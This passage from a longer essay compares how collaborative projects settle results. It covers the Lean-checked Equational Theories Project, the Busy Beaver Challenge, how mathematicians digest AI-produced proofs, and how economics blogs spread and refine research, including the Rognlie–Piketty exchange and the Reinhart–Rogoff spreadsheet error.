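By 16 October 2024 only 362 implications were still unknown. The participants settled the last one on 14 April 2025, so they spent most of the project on less than 0.002 per cent of the questions. The hardest question was whether law 1729, *x* = (*y* ⋄ *y*) ⋄ ((*y* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *y*), implies law 817, *x* = *x* ⋄ ((*x* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ (*x* ⋄ *x*)). It does not, but finding a magma that shows this and formalising the argument took several months. Contributors had to combine many of the techniques they had developed for easier cases. The Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines, and several people wrote parts of it.

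### The last finite case

Some implications hold in every finite magma but fail in some infinite ones. One example starts from law 1117, *x* = *y* ⋄ ((*y* ⋄ (*x* ⋄ *z*)) ⋄ *z*). Under this law, combining *x* with *z* on the right, then with *y* on the left, and repeating both steps gives *x* again. In a finite magma, each step must be reversible, because a map from a finite set to itself that never sends two elements to the same place must reach every element. The cycle can therefore start with the *y* step and still return to *x*. Setting *y* and *z* equal to *x* then gives law 2441, *x* = (*x* ⋄ ((*x* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *x*)) ⋄ *x*, so every finite magma that satisfies law 1117 also satisfies law 2441.

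An infinite magma can satisfy law 1117 without satisfying law 2441. One example is the integers with *x* ⋄ *y* defined as 2*x* minus half of *y*, rounding the half down. Law 1117 holds for all integers, but law 2441 fails for *x* = 1, because 1 ⋄ 1 is 2, 2 ⋄ 1 is 4, 1 ⋄ 4 is 0, and 0 ⋄ 1 is 0, where the law requires 1.

The participants therefore added a second goal, to settle every implication for finite magmas alone. When they published their paper, they still did not know whether law 677, *x* = *y* ⋄ (*x* ⋄ ((*y* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *y*)), implies law 255, *x* = ((*x* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *x*, in every finite magma. Only this question and its dual remained open. They suspected that the implication fails, but most of their techniques could not produce a counterexample. *Equation 677*, a chapter of the project's online notes, collects what they learned, beginning with basic properties that any finite counterexample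 would need to have.

In December 2026 David Roberts announced in *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (theHigherGeometer, 2026) that some finite magmas satisfy law 677 but not law 255, which also settles the dual implication. A page on the project's website, where anyone can enter a finite magma and see which laws it satisfies, confirmed the refutation. Twenty months after the project met its main goal, a newcomer could still find the open question, read what others had tried and test an answer within minutes, though few open questions on any forum allow this after so long.

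### From a chat message to a checked proof

Contributors discussed their ideas on Zulip, a chat service that sorts messages by topic and that Lean users already favoured. They coordinated and submitted their work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An organiser posted a task there, and a contributor claimed it by commenting. A script stopped anyone else from claiming the same task. The contributor then wrote a proof in Lean and submitted it as a proposed change to the shared code. Automatic checks rebuilt the project and ran the proofs through additional checking programs, and a maintainer reviewed the change before adding it. In an earlier Lean project, Tao had kept the list of tasks and claims by hand, which took a lot of time. The team formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the automated system for claiming tasks.

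Lean code is hard to read, so contributors also wrote a "blueprint", a document that explains the arguments in ordinary mathematical language and links each one to its code. In most Lean projects people write the blueprint first, because they already have a proof and only need to translate it into Lean. In this project nobody had the proofs in advance, so contributors wrote the blueprint as they worked, and it became the only comprehensive record of the techniques.

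The website did much of what a progress summary does. A dashboard counted the implications that were proved, conjectured or unknown, and updated automatically whenever the Lean code changed. Another page listed what each law implied and which laws implied it. If a visitor entered a finite magma that settled an open question, the site gave instructions for submitting it. Latecomers to Polymath1, by contrast, depended on Gowers or Tao having recently written a summary. Tao still kept a log of the new project, daily during its busiest period, because nobody could easily reconstruct from code and chat messages how the work had felt at the time.

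The project still needed hosts, but their work changed. The maintainers welcomed newcomers, created tasks, helped people who were stuck, repaired scripts and reviewed the basic definitions. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the senior scientists in a large experiment, who spend more time managing the work than doing it. Bolan and colleagues also regretted not having organised a team of maintainers before the project began. With too few reviewers at first, contributors developed their own theory of "free magmas" before noticing that Lean's shared library already contained one, and by then switching was not worth the effort. Mechanical checking did not prevent this duplication because it tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it is redundant.

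### Why the project worked

Bolan and colleagues give several reasons for the project's success. Like Polymath8, it had a clear goal, numbers that showed how much work remained, and parts that people could work on without understanding the rest. It also required little advanced mathematics, so people without graduate training could contribute. Everyone used the same chat channel, code repository and formal language. Existing proof-search programs could handle many of the implications, and participants welcomed unplanned methods.

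Perhaps the most unusual advantage of the Equational Theories Project was that its implications varied widely in difficulty. A technique that failed on one implication might still settle thousands of easier ones, whereas in Polymath4 an idea that failed to lower the exponent yielded little. Participants could quickly find out whether an idea had any value, and they had a large collection of methods to try by the time they reached the hardest cases.

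Most of these reasons concern the problem and would have helped in any format. But the project would have been impossible without Lean, since many of the informal proofs contained serious errors that nobody could have found by hand among so many contributions. A small neural network, trained on part of the results, predicted the remaining answers with 99.7 per cent accuracy. It still misclassified about 66,000 implications, and nobody could have told which from the predictions alone. A later contest listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, uses the same 4,694 laws. In the first stage, AI models only had to answer yes or no, but in the second they must also supply a proof or a counterexample that Lean can check.

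The method's speed also had a drawback, because running automatic provers so early may have settled some implications before anyone found a more interesting proof. For example, the participants developed a sophisticated theory of law 854 before finite counterexamples made it unnecessary for their purpose. They would not have found the theory if they had found the counterexamples first. A group that measures its progress by the number of questions it settles has little reason to look for a better explanation of one it has already settled.

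### The Busy Beaver Challenge

A slightly earlier project came to use machine checking almost by accident. A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. BB(5), the fifth Busy Beaver number, is the largest number of steps that a machine with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, can take before stopping. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the maximum means showing that every such machine that runs longer never stops.

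Earlier claims about the problem were public, but other people could not easily check them or build on them. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) recall in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that Allen Brady's 1983 proof for four states relied on reading long printouts of the most difficult machines' behaviour until he had determined "to the author's satisfaction" that they would never stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 five-state machines unsolved, but its code, about 6,000 lines, was undocumented. In 2008 Joachim Hertel claimed to have only 100 left after dealing with 900 by hand, but he apparently did not release the code or those 900 proofs.

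In 2022 Tristan Stérin started the Busy Beaver Challenge, a website with a chat server and a wiki, for people to work on the problem together. Participants wrote "deciders", programs that can tell whether machines of a certain type will stop. A decider's results could be added to the record only after its author had supplied a written proof that it was correct and someone else had independently reproduced the results. Participants measured progress by the number of machines still undecided. One of Georgiev's techniques, after others had understood and simplified it, decided more than 99.8 per cent of the machines that did not simply loop.

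Most contributors had no academic post, and some were anonymous. In about the first three years after the launch, about 400 people wrote some 135,000 chat messages. Motivated newcomers could build on existing results, but many said the disorderly discussion overwhelmed them. A few "research maintainers" had to keep track of what the group knew.

In the spring of 2024 a contributor using the name mxdys surprised the group by releasing a proof in Coq, another proof assistant. It went through all 181,385,789 machines to be considered, though other participants had thought this would take too much computation for a proof assistant. The proof first took about 13 hours to run on an ordinary laptop, and later versions took 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. It included two years of the group's work and new methods by mxdys. Thirteen machines had needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000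 lines long. The Coq proof made the rule about independent reproduction obsolete, and nobody had to know who mxdys was to accept the result.

Both projects reached the same standard, but Tao's group required Lean from the beginning, while the Busy Beaver group accepted work in any programming language and formalised it later. Requiring a proof assistant early makes results easier to combine, but it might have kept out some of the programmers who wrote the first deciders. Neither approach makes a hard problem easy. In 2025 Blanchard and colleagues still had about 1,214 undecided six-state machines, and they predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(6). One of these machines, Antihydra, stops only if a statement similar to the notoriously difficult Collatz conjecture is false.

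### What the software cannot check

A proof assistant checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what its author meant. Someone who misplaces a bracket when typing law 255 may get a valid proof about a different law. Bolan and colleagues stress that only people can catch such mistakes. The Busy Beaver group made this easier by putting its main theorem and the necessary definitions in a separate file of 121 lines, readable without knowing Coq. A sceptic therefore has to read those 121 lines instead of the more than 27,000 in the proof. Coq experts also examined the code to make sure it did not exploit a bug in Coq.

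Software around the proof assistant can fail too. In the Equational Theories Project, programs outside Lean combine the direct results into the full set of 22 million. Lean also cannot prevent a faulty script from producing thousands of false conjectures that waste people's time. The maintainers had to find such faults through testing and users' reports.

Some fields are also much harder to formalise than others. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives an example from his own subject, the study of how much time or memory problems require. One proof relies on the fact that a computer can quickly carry out a few very simple operations in a row. This was so obvious that he left it out when he explained the proof on his blog the year before, but he found it very complicated to prove in Lean. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of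 another result of this kind, and he suggested that readers might as well ignore what he had written.

The gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning is small for magmas, because mathematicians agree on what a magma is, but it would be much larger for conceptual alignment work. Lean could verify a theorem about every agent that meets some formal definition of having a goal, but researchers could still disagree about whether a trained model meets that definition, or whether the definition captures what they were worried about.

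### Understanding proofs by AI

Contributors to the Equational Theories Project had hoped that language models would write many of the proofs, but the models of the time helped mostly with programming. Models were soon able to do more of the proving. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, describes a 2026 project on semigroups, which are magmas that satisfy the associative law. For each small semigroup, the team wanted either a finite list of laws from which all its other laws follow, or a proof that no such list exists. AI agents searched for the proofs and wrote the code, another agent rebuilt the proofs, and Lean checked them. The five authors chose the targets, approved the results and restarted stalled agents, using about 1,100 prompts over three months. They covered all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements without recruiting any strangers.

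AI also began to solve famous problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), some of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean proofs. A Lean proof spares readers months of checking whether a result holds, but they may still need months to understand why it does. Henry Yuen had proved in 2016 that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once must shrink as the number of copies grows, and one of the AI proofs showed that it shrinks much faster than he had shown. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it came with a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it. He was pleased that it started where his own paper had stopped. His result had accumulated by the three tests, although it was an AI that built on it.

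Fortnow had learned the difference between checking and understanding as a graduate student in 1985. He recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he spent many hours confirming every step of a difficult handwritten proof. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition instead, and he couldn't give any. He understood the result only years later, after writing a different proof of it with a colleague. He thought complaints that the AI papers were poorly written were a little unfair, because people's early proofs are often just as messy, and he hoped that others would produce simpler versions.

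Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a practical reason to want such versions. He argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so a supply of correct answers cannot replace that understanding. The mathematician Thomas Bloom makes a similar point about a single result in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, where he describes a vital role for people in discussing, improving and exploring the consequences of an AI's proof.

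Tao has done some of this work on his blog. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao 2026), he explains a result that someone found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Such a map is locally invertible if nearby points always go to different places. A string wound twice around a pole has this property, because nearby parts touch different parts of the pole, even though points a full turn apart can touch the same place. According to the conjecture, a locally invertible map of this kind never sends two different points to the same place, even if they are far apart.

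The counterexample, a map in three variables, can be checked with two short calculations. One shows that it is locally invertible, and the other shows that it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). But the calculations don't explain why such a map should exist. For the first to work, as many as 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients. Tao called this a "massive miracle". Someone had already explained the example geometrically in a post on X, and Tao rewrote that explanation with less advanced mathematics and as few miracles as he could, though some remained. Two weeks later he did something similar for a conjecture on shifted waves in Tao (2026), *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*.

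People can also digest a result as a group. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that faster methods could only reduce the exponent to some fixed fraction of *n*. The new algorithm's exponent is roughly (*n* log log *n*)/√(log *n*), which falls below any fixed fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

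Fortnow described the response in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that fell short of the best possible bound, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. He also mentioned a consequence for other computations that Bernardo Subercaseaux had pointed out on X. Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves, along with Ryan Williams, were going to verify and study the original proof with OpenAI. People still had to compare the formal statement with the written one, because the theorem in OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, though one strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

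The refutation also affected many theorems that researchers had already proved of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard". Those theorems remain valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard. Fortnow noted that the problems may still be hard. Because the researchers had stated their assumption, anyone can identify which conclusions have lost their support and look for another argument.

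Proof assistants can also give people a reason to put off explaining their work. Fortnow observed on the blog Computational Complexity (September 2026) that mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, were using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. This is a little like Galileo's anagram, but more useful to others, who can rely on a theorem that Lean has checked even before they understand it.

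Much of the digestion so far has appeared on personal blogs and social media, where later researchers may struggle to find it. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a single website where mathematicians can examine, discuss, correct and attribute proofs by AI, and argues that existing journals were not designed for such proofs. A shared site could make explanations like Tao's easier to find, if enough mathematicians are willing to write them.

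## Debate without an agreed test: academic economics blogging

Economists have nothing like Lean. Two competent economists can accept the same model and the same data and still disagree about what caused a recession.

Even so, a blog can spread a result to people who would not otherwise have found it. It can also improve the result, for example when a reader notices a mistake. Sometimes it can settle the result, so that people who disagreed at first come to rely on the same answer. Economics blogs are very good at spreading results and have improved some of them, but they have seldom settled anything without help from a dataset or a formal paper.

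### What happens when a blog links to a paper

David McKenzie and Berk Özler, two World Bank economists who write a blog themselves, carried out the main study of these effects. *Quantifying Some of the Impacts of Economics Blogs* (2014), the published version, reports that links from blogs cause a "striking increase" in how often people view and download papers. The detailed figures here come from a 2012 draft, *The Impact of Economics Blogs*.

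They used RePEc (Research Papers in Economics), a database that then listed about 430,000 working papers and 675,000 journal articles. It publishes monthly counts of how many times people view each paper's abstract and download the paper. McKenzie and Özler found 107 papers that had received a link from one of eight blogs between January 2007 and June 2011. They left out papers less than three months old, because a new paper gets attention from many directions at once. They then compared the month of the link with the same paper's average over up to two years on either side:

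| Blog | Extra abstract views in the month of the link | Extra downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Freakonomics | 466 | 100 (not statistically significant) |
| Paul Krugman | 447 | 83 |
| Marginal Revolution | 295 | 39 |
| Baseline Scenario | 150 | 35 |
| Economix | 134 | 20 |
| Overcoming Bias | 103 | 19 |
| Chris Blattman | 95 | 25 |
| Aid Watch | 68 | 17 |

These effects are large, given that an average paper in the best-known American working paper series, run by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), received about 10 abstract views and 4 downloads a month through RePEc. McKenzie and Özler found almost no rise in views or downloads in the month before a link, which suggests that bloggers were not just linking to papers that were already becoming popular.

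The attention did not last. A paper by Douglas Irwin on American tariffs in the 1880s was downloaded less than once a month in 2009. Krugman blogged about it in February 2010, and it was downloaded 151 times that month, but by April it was back to less than one download a month. McKenzie and Özler could not tell whether such bursts lead to more citations, which would be better evidence that other researchers build on the work. To test this, they asked a couple of the most popular bloggers to choose at random which papers to write about, but the bloggers did not want to.

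The draft also includes a survey of people in development economics, the study of poorer countries. Half of the assistant professors who read blogs said a blog post had led them to read a new paper in the past month. Only 10 per cent said a post had changed their view of whether some policy works, compared with 44 per cent of field staff. Stubbornness may partly explain the difference, but the professors also already knew more of the evidence, so a blog post was less likely to tell them something decisive.

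### Opinions changed more easily than knowledge

To find out what readers learn, McKenzie and Özler ran an experiment with their new blog, Development Impact. In April 2011 they sent two emails recommending the blog to a random half of a group of 619 graduate students and field workers. Two months later they surveyed the whole group, and 445 replied. About 18 per cent of those who had received no emails had read the blog in the past month, and the emails raised this share by 10 percentage points.

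The survey included six difficult questions about material from the blog. People who had received no emails answered 0.91 questions correctly on average, and those who had received them did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The emails also did not make people more likely to change their minds about a policy, but they improved opinions of the World Bank's research by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

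If that improvement came entirely from reading the blog, it must have come from the small group who read it because of the emails. McKenzie and Özler estimate a rise of almost three points for that group. The average rating without the emails was already 7.7, so a typical reader's rating would have ended up above the maximum of ten. The estimate is very uncertain, but it may also mean that the emails had an effect of their own. They told recipients, "We consider you our most important audience for such a blog", which could have improved some people's opinion of the World Bank before they read any posts.

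McKenzie and Özler also compared readers of the blog with similar people who did not read it, regardless of which emails they had received. Readers answered 0.66 more questions correctly. But people who choose to read a blog about research methods may already know more than non-readers of similar age, education and reading habits. In the published abstract, McKenzie and Özler rightly claim only "some suggestive evidence" that a blog increases knowledge for the average reader but not for someone who needed encouragement to read it.

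McKenzie and Özler claimed more in earlier versions of *The Impact of Economics Blogs*. In the first draft (2011), they wrote that a blog can "transform attitudes" and that blogging raises economists' reputations above those of colleagues with similar publication records. They based the claim about reputation on a survey in which 299 American academics named living economists they admired. Among economists of similar rank in RePEc, bloggers were about 40 percentage points more likely to be on the list. But Krugman and Steven Levitt, two of the bloggers on it, had each won a leading prize for young economists before they started blogging. McKenzie and Özler acknowledged that this was only a correlation, and the comparison does not appear in the 2012 draft.

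They had meanwhile been posting their results on their blog, Development Impact, partly to get comments that would improve the paper, as they wrote in *The Impact of Economic Blogs*. In *The Impact of Blogs Part II*, they asked readers for examples of blog posts that had changed economic policy. One reader, Tim Worstall, replied that he had been told his posts on the gender pay gap had led a British party to support parental leave that couples could share. The 2011 draft includes this story and notes that Worstall had no documented proof. Later versions of the paper were more cautious, but it is unclear how much the comments contributed to this, since journal referees may have asked for the same changes.

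Good examples of influence on policy were hard to find. Levitt could think of many cases where his blog should have affected policy, but none where it did. The clearest successes in the 2011 draft involved facts that someone could check. David Roodman, for example, pointed out that visitors to the lending website Kiva appeared to be choosing which borrowers would get loans, when nearly all of those borrowers already had the money. The New York Times covered the story and Kiva changed its website.

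### From a blog comment to a published paper

One of the best-documented cases of a blog contributing to economic research began with a comment on Thomas Piketty's bestseller *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty, a French economist, predicted that the owners of capital, such as shares, houses and machines, would receive a growing share of national income. If people save a fraction *s* of their income and the economy grows at rate *g*, the ratio of capital to annual income tends towards *s*/*g*. For example, with savings of 12 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, capital is eventually worth four years' income. If growth slows to 1.5 per cent, capital eventually rises to eight years' income.

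The owners' share of income is this ratio multiplied by *r*, the rate of return on capital. More capital usually means a lower return, because people make the most profitable investments first. The owners' share therefore rises only if the return falls proportionally less than the amount of capital rises.

In April 2014, Matthew Rognlie, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a comment on Marginal Revolution, a blog by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. The comment was 459 words long (Tankersley, *Meet the 26-year-old who's taking on Thomas Piketty's ominous warnings about inequality*). Rognlie argued that Thomas Piketty had overlooked the effect of depreciation, the loss of value as machines wear out and software becomes obsolete.

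The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. An elasticity of 1.5 means roughly that when capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper to use, businesses use 1.5 per cent more of it relative to their output. The cost of using capital includes depreciation, but Piketty needed to know how the amount of capital responds to the return left after depreciation.

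Rognlie took 5 per cent as a plausible figure for both the return and depreciation, so that capital costs 10 per cent of its value a year to use. If the return falls by a tenth, to 4.5 per cent, the cost of using capital falls by only a twentieth, to 9.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, businesses then use about 8 per cent more capital relative to output, but its owners earn 10 per cent less on each unit, so their income falls relative to output. It would rise only if the elasticity were above about 2, which Rognlie called "already a very high value". Consulting by RPM's *More on Piketty* (2014) quotes the passage at length.

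Cowen turned the comment into a separate post, and other bloggers discussed it. In *More on Piketty*, the economist Bob Murphy concluded that Piketty's entire case was "built on quicksand". Rognlie's own conclusion was much narrower. By June he had expanded the comment into a paper, *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (Rognlie, 2014), which found that published estimates of the elasticity were well below the values Piketty's argument needed. He added that rejecting this mechanism did not mean rejecting all of Piketty's themes, and that unequal wages remained an important issue.

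The note also raised a problem with how Piketty measured capital, a version of which Tabarrok had explained on Marginal Revolution. An asset that pays $100 a year for ever is worth $1,000 when the interest rate is 10 per cent and $2,000 when it is 5 per cent. The owner appears to have twice as much capital but still receives $100 a year. Rising asset prices, especially house prices, can therefore look like capital accumulation even when nobody has built anything.

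Other economists responded to the note on their own blogs. Brad DeLong, who was more sympathetic to Piketty, wrote in Equitable Growth's *Daily Piketty* (2014) that Rognlie was completely right if all else was equal, including that profits reflect what extra capital adds to production. Nick Bunker, in a post excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2014), objected instead that if new technology makes machines cheaper, the owners' share can rise without the very high elasticity that Piketty's explanation needs.

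The final paper, *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015), treats the two explanations separately. Rognlie considered the one about cheaper machines more plausible than Piketty's, though still unlikely. By then he also had much more evidence, from the national accounts of seven large economies between 1948 and 2010. He divided the owners' share into housing and everything else. Housing rose from about 3 per cent of income to 9 per cent, while the rest of the private sector fell from 23 to 20, so the whole long-term increase came from housing. He thought scarce land and more expensive construction could explain much of this increase, because people do not cut back much on housing when rents rise.

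Most of these data came from a database that Piketty had compiled with Gabriel Zucman. Rognlie could disagree with Piketty's theory and still build on his measurements, which is a useful kind of accumulation. The paper appeared in a Brookings Institution journal that prints comments by other economists alongside its articles. One comment was by Robert Solow, who had won a Nobel prize for his theory of growth. Solow (2015) wrote that the question behind the paper, how far the return on capital falls as capital increases, was fundamental.

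Rognlie's argument changed a good deal between the comment and the published paper. The comment identified a mistake in reasoning, the note brought in existing estimates, and the paper added a new measurement. Blog readers gave Rognlie attention and some serious objections, but he still had to spend about a year doing ordinary research. On LessWrong, the post is often the final version, even when the comments contain enough material to improve it.

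The housing measurement didn't end the argument about Piketty. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen thought Rognlie was completely correct and Piketty had produced no effective response. On Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong readers, Scott Alexander thought the finding partly restated Piketty's view, since landlords are a classic example of people who live off what they own. Smith (2015), in *Piketty's Three Big Mistakes*, saw it as a reason to tax land and to change how cities regulate its use. Anyone can check the share of income that goes to housing against the national accounts, but data can't settle whether the finding refutes Piketty, because that depends on which of his claims one considers essential.

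### Disputes about numbers

The debate over Piketty also produced a smaller dispute that the participants resolved within a few posts. The economists Per Krusell and Tony Smith argued that, in the standard textbook model, capital tends towards *s*/(*g* + *δ*) times annual output, where *s* is the share of output that people save, before subtracting depreciation, and *δ* is the rate of depreciation. Since *δ* doesn't shrink when growth slows, the ratio of capital to output rises much less than Piketty predicted. DeLong objected that the depreciation rate in one of their examples, 10 per cent a year, was too high.

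Tabarrok looked up the official figures and reported them in another post on Marginal Revolution. Depreciation was about 15 per cent of American output, and capital was worth about four years' output, so the depreciation rate was about 3.75 per cent. He had already made a similar comparison using a rate of 5 per cent. When growth slowed from 3 to 1 per cent, the ratio of capital to output rose from 3.75 to 5 in the textbook model but more than doubled under Piketty's assumption about saving. The results were much the same with the lower depreciation rate.

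Krusell replied that their main objection did not depend on the rate. If growth stopped and people kept adding to their capital, as Piketty assumed, replacing worn-out capital would eventually take up everything the economy produced. DeLong was right about the number, but it made little difference to the conclusion. The exchange could end quickly because the number was public and everyone knew which calculation to repeat.

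The best-known correction of this kind concerned government debt. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90 per cent of annual output had shrunk by an average of 0.1 per cent a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited the result in support of spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce it for a class and could not. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he found that a formula in it had left out five countries.

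In April 2013 Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a working paper that corrected this error and changed which years to include and how to weight the countries. With these changes, average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2 per cent. Bloggers made the paper famous within a day or so, and Reinhart and Rogoff soon acknowledged the spreadsheet error but defended their other choices. The economist Arindrajit Dube then showed in a guest post on one of the blogs that high debt was more closely related to slow growth in the years before it than in the years after, which suggested that slow growth might be causing the debt. The blogs spread the correction and published Dube's improvement to it, but making the correction had required the original spreadsheet.

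A year later the Financial Times reported errors in Piketty's spreadsheets as well, and many economists reacted according to whose side they were on. In *Criticisms of Piketty* on Econbrowser, James Hamilton agreed that one faulty spreadsheet did not refute the evidence of rising inequality, but pointed out that the same defence would have applied to Reinhart and Rogoff. He was amused that Krugman, who had criticised them harshly, was now defending Piketty. Cowen advised readers to separate whether an author is right from how much to admire the author now. That is good advice for any forum where readers vote, because a vote can easily express either agreement with an author or admiration for them.

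### Disputes between models

Some disputes lasted for years because they couldn't be settled by checking a spreadsheet. In 2009 Scott Sumner, an economist at Bentley University, started a blog to argue that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had made the recession much worse by keeping money too tight. He wanted it to aim for steady growth in nominal GDP, the total value of what the economy produces at current prices. With a target of 5 per cent, the bank would accept 3 per cent inflation in a year when real output grew by 2 per cent, but 6 per cent inflation if output shrank by 1 per cent. It would therefore do more to support spending in a recession than a bank that always aimed for the same inflation rate.

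Economists had discussed this idea since the 1970s, but Sumner did much to revive it. His blog spread the proposal and perhaps made it respectable. In 2012 Michael Woodford, a leading monetary theorist, recommended a similar target at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole. But the Federal Reserve kept its inflation target. Economists still disagree about whether Sumner's policy would have prevented the worst of the recession, and they have no way to test it on the events of 2008.

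A dispute in the 2010s over neo-Fisherism was more theoretical. It began from the Fisher equation, in which the nominal interest rate equals the real interest rate plus expected inflation. If the real rate is 1 per cent in the long run and a central bank holds its nominal rate at 3 per cent forever, expected inflation has to settle at 2 per cent, if it settles at all. John Cochrane, Stephen Williamson and others argued on their blogs that a central bank might therefore have to raise its interest rate to increase inflation, the opposite of the usual advice.

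Their critics accepted the equation but doubted that the economy would settle there. They argued that a higher interest rate would first discourage spending and reduce inflation. Lower inflation would make borrowing more expensive in real terms and discourage spending further, so inflation would keep falling. Which side is right depends largely on how people form expectations. Woodford and Mariana García-Schmidt later published a model in which people think only a limited number of steps ahead, and it supported the usual advice. But economists who prefer a different assumption about expectations need not accept that result.

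Data have not helped much, because central banks almost never fix an interest rate and then ignore inflation. People examining Deolalikar's proof could test his argument on XORSAT, where they already knew the answer, but neither side in the neo-Fisherian dispute had such a case. Still, the models made the disagreement more precise. A newcomer can learn that it is mainly about expectations, whereas it is harder to learn what many disputes on alignment forums are about.

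### Working papers, records and paid reviewers

Economists who argue on blogs can rely on several institutions that the blogs did not create. One is the working paper, a complete draft that economists circulate and cite, often years before a journal publishes it. Working papers let Herndon's correction and Rognlie's note reach other researchers quickly, with enough detail for them to check the argument. Summaries also help. *The Piketty theory controversy*, a guide published by the think tank Bruegel, groups bloggers' arguments under the points in dispute, such as the elasticity of substitution. It resembles a Polymath progress summary, though it mainly reports who argued what.

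RePEc's website IDEAS gives each paper a page listing later work that cites it. IDEAS has also listed blog posts that mention the paper, using EconAcademics, a RePEc service that collects posts about research. Someone who finds a paper can therefore find an objection to it on a blog they have never heard of. The list of posts is probably incomplete, since McKenzie and Özler found that only 6 per cent of blog links to older papers went to RePEc.

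The record can also lead readers to a newer version. The IDEAS page for the 2011 draft of *The Impact of Economics Blogs* lists the more cautious 2014 article among related works, but readers have to compare the two to see which claims changed. LessWrong shows which later posts link to an essay, but writers there less often replace an early post with a more careful version that becomes the standard citation.

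Neither RePEc nor a blog guarantees that an expert will read a paper closely. The Unjournal, a nonprofit, pays experts to evaluate publicly available research in economics and related fields, and publishes their reports and ratings. It does not publish the papers themselves, so authors can still send them to a journal. Unlike karma, payment rewards experts for reading an unfashionable paper carefully.

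Evaluating work quickly is harder. In April 2026 The Unjournal asked nine people on its team how it should evaluate work on AI, and summarised their answers in its *Response Synthesis* (2026). Three thought it should go ahead with an evaluation even if it could find only one evaluator. Another suggested asking experts to spend an hour on a single crucial claim instead of reviewing a whole paper. The team also disagreed about whether to evaluate some quick analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord of how fast AI would keep improving. One person thought it was too late, while another thought the evidence had become so contested that an evaluation would be especially useful.

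One person also wanted very fast evaluations of forum posts, which is close to what alignment forums lack. But most commenters were reluctant to take on technical AI safety, and one doubted there was room for it alongside AI conferences and the planned Alignment Journal. The Unjournal's experience is mainly with empirical social science, where evaluators can examine data and statistical methods. It would be harder to tell an evaluator what to check in an essay like Christiano's.

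### Where economists argue now

By 2026, much of this discussion had moved from independent blogs to Substack newsletters and to social media such as X and Bluesky. Krugman, for example, left The New York Times at the end of 2024 and now writes mainly on Substack. Marginal Revolution is still a blog. Short posts on social media spread results quickly, but they are harder to find a year later than a blog post with a title and a comment thread.

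Long arguments still appear online before journal review. For example, The Unjournal's team suggested evaluating *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a Substack essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but could be right about a future in which machines can do almost all human work. Capital would then replace labour very easily, so the elasticity could be as high as his prediction requires. More than a decade after Rognlie's comment, people who disagree about the future of inequality can still use this elasticity to state their disagreement.

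### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of an economist's blog. Robin Hanson, a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias in 2006 as a group blog about why people believe false things and how they could do better. Yudkowsky became one of its main writers and posted almost every day for long periods. Nick Bostrom, another contributor, first posted his parliamentary model of moral uncertainty there. When LessWrong opened in 2009, Yudkowsky's posts moved to the new site and became its core reading, while Overcoming Bias became mostly Hanson's own blog.

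Overcoming Bias was also one of the eight blogs in McKenzie and Özler's study. It had about 4,000 page views a day, roughly a tenth of Marginal Revolution's, but its readers were more likely to click through to a paper. A link brought an older paper about ten times as many abstract views as an average NBER paper received in a month. At least some readers therefore used the blog to find academic research.

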